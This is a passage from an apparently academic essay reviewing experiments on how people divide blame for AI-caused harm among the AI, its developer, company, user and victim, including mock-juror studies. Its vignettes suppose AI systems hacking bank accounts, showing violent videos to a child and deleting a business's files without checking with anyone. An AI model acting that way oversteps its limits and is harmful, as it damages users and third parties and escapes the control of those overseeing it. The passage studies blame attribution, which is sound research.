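Joo then ran two experiments in which some participants read a description that made the AI seem more like a person. In the first, with 163 participants, the description presented the AI as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. In the second, with 101 participants, an AI named Tony showed violent videos to a small child, and the description said Tony could "make intentional decisions" and liked to play the guitar. Participants again had to divide up 100 percent.

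| Party | Separate ratings: plain AI | Separate ratings: humanlike AI | Shares of 100%: plain AI | Shares of 100%: humanlike AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6% | 10% |
| Programmer | 5.8 | 6.1 | 23% | 25% |
| Company | 5.6 | 6.0 | 29% | 23% |
| Company's AI management team | Not included | Not included | 31% | 30% |
| Government | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11% | 11% |

In both experiments, participants blamed the AI more when it seemed more human. They blamed the company less only when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame. When they could blame everyone as much as they liked, they blamed the company slightly more, though this could have been chance.

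The fixed total is a serious problem because any blame the AI gains must be taken from the other parties. If blame is not a fixed sum, the experiment forces people to express a view they may not hold. The drop in the company's blame was also fairly small (d = −0.34) and statistically weak. Joo reports a 4.5 percent probability of a result this strong by chance, but this counts only results in the predicted direction. Counting both directions roughly doubles the probability, to above the usual limit of 5 percent. Even in the Tony story, the company received more than twice as much blame as the AI.

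In the experiment with separate ratings, the description also didn't change how much participants liked or trusted the AI. This is a problem for using the results to test Hume, because he thought blame was a kind of displeasure. Participants may have been judging who was at fault without feeling any blame in Hume's sense. They also didn't show the loss of trust that often goes with relational blame.

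In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the hacking story. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests, and the AI chose on its own to hack the accounts. Participants blamed the developer similarly in both versions, so the AI's independence did not obviously reduce the developer's blame. However, the developer's conduct also differed between the versions, and the two effects could have canceled out. Adding the developer lowered blame for the user but hardly changed blame for the AI.

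A purely technical description of an AI system can also shift blame. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that plans and a separate tool that acts, without giving either a personality, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Participants could blame every party fully, but they may have blamed the user less because the story had more parties. The two figures come from groups recruited for different studies, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop.

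Other evidence counts against shielding. Kneer and Christen found that people blamed the general more for sending an AI pilot than for sending a human one (d = 0.65). They still describe people as partly excusing humans who work with autonomous systems, because the general who sent the AI received less blame than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. That comparison is misleading, since ordering an attack on a factory is very different from bombing soldiers who have surrendered. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) also describes responsibility shifting onto the human in a team with an AI, and attributes this to people seeing the AI as less autonomous. If that explanation is right, a company might weaken the effect by stressing its AI's autonomy.

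People may see a personality in an AI even without encouragement from companies. In interviews for *A Life of Its Own* (2026), people who had configured their own AI companions and understood how they worked still felt that the companions had their own perspective. One woman had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school, and her companion later looked up its website. She took this as a sign that it mattered to him.

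None of these experiments tests what a character-based account implies about the coding agent. A fondness for hiking is not a vice and is unrelated to how an AI distributes vaccines. A better experiment would tell all participants that the agent deleted a customer's files and that the developer had seen 3 deletions in 1,000 test runs. Half would also read that the agent disregards users' interests when it is stuck. All participants would then rate separately how much they blame the agent and the developer. If those who read about the agent's character blamed the developer less, the description would be the reason, because both groups would know the same facts about what the developer did. They might also blame the developer more, since people could reasonably ask why anyone would sell such an agent.

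### When jurors may not blame the AI

In a real trial, jurors can't assign a share of the fault to an AI, because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied who gets that share instead. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases and divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. They then told participants that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

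Of the 190 people whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 36 percent gave the AI some fault at first. In one case, an AI deleted a business's files. One participant put 65 percent of the fault on the AI because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and none on the company, which had not been directly involved. Another gave the AI 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

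How much people blamed the AI correlated only weakly with how far they thought AI systems could plan or feel. The correlations were about 0.1 and may have been zero. Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems people use every day, not the ones in the stories, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with Joo's.

Three participants divided the fault for a leaked manuscript identically at first but did different things with the AI's 15 percent.

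| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved fault to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the company should answer for everything its AI does, only the first of these participants divided the fault correctly. By that standard, participants moved some of the AI's fault to the victim or the user in 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed the AI. If a proportional increase in the victim's or user's share is also acceptable, the figure falls to 27 percent. The lower figure has some basis in legal practice, because American courts often divide a bankrupt defendant's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. Some of the changes may also be noise,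 but the amount is unknown because no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list.

Even the lower figure matters to victims, who may receive less money if jurors put more of the fault on them. California's law stops a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously, but jurors who believe it did may still hold the company less responsible than if the AI had been an employee.
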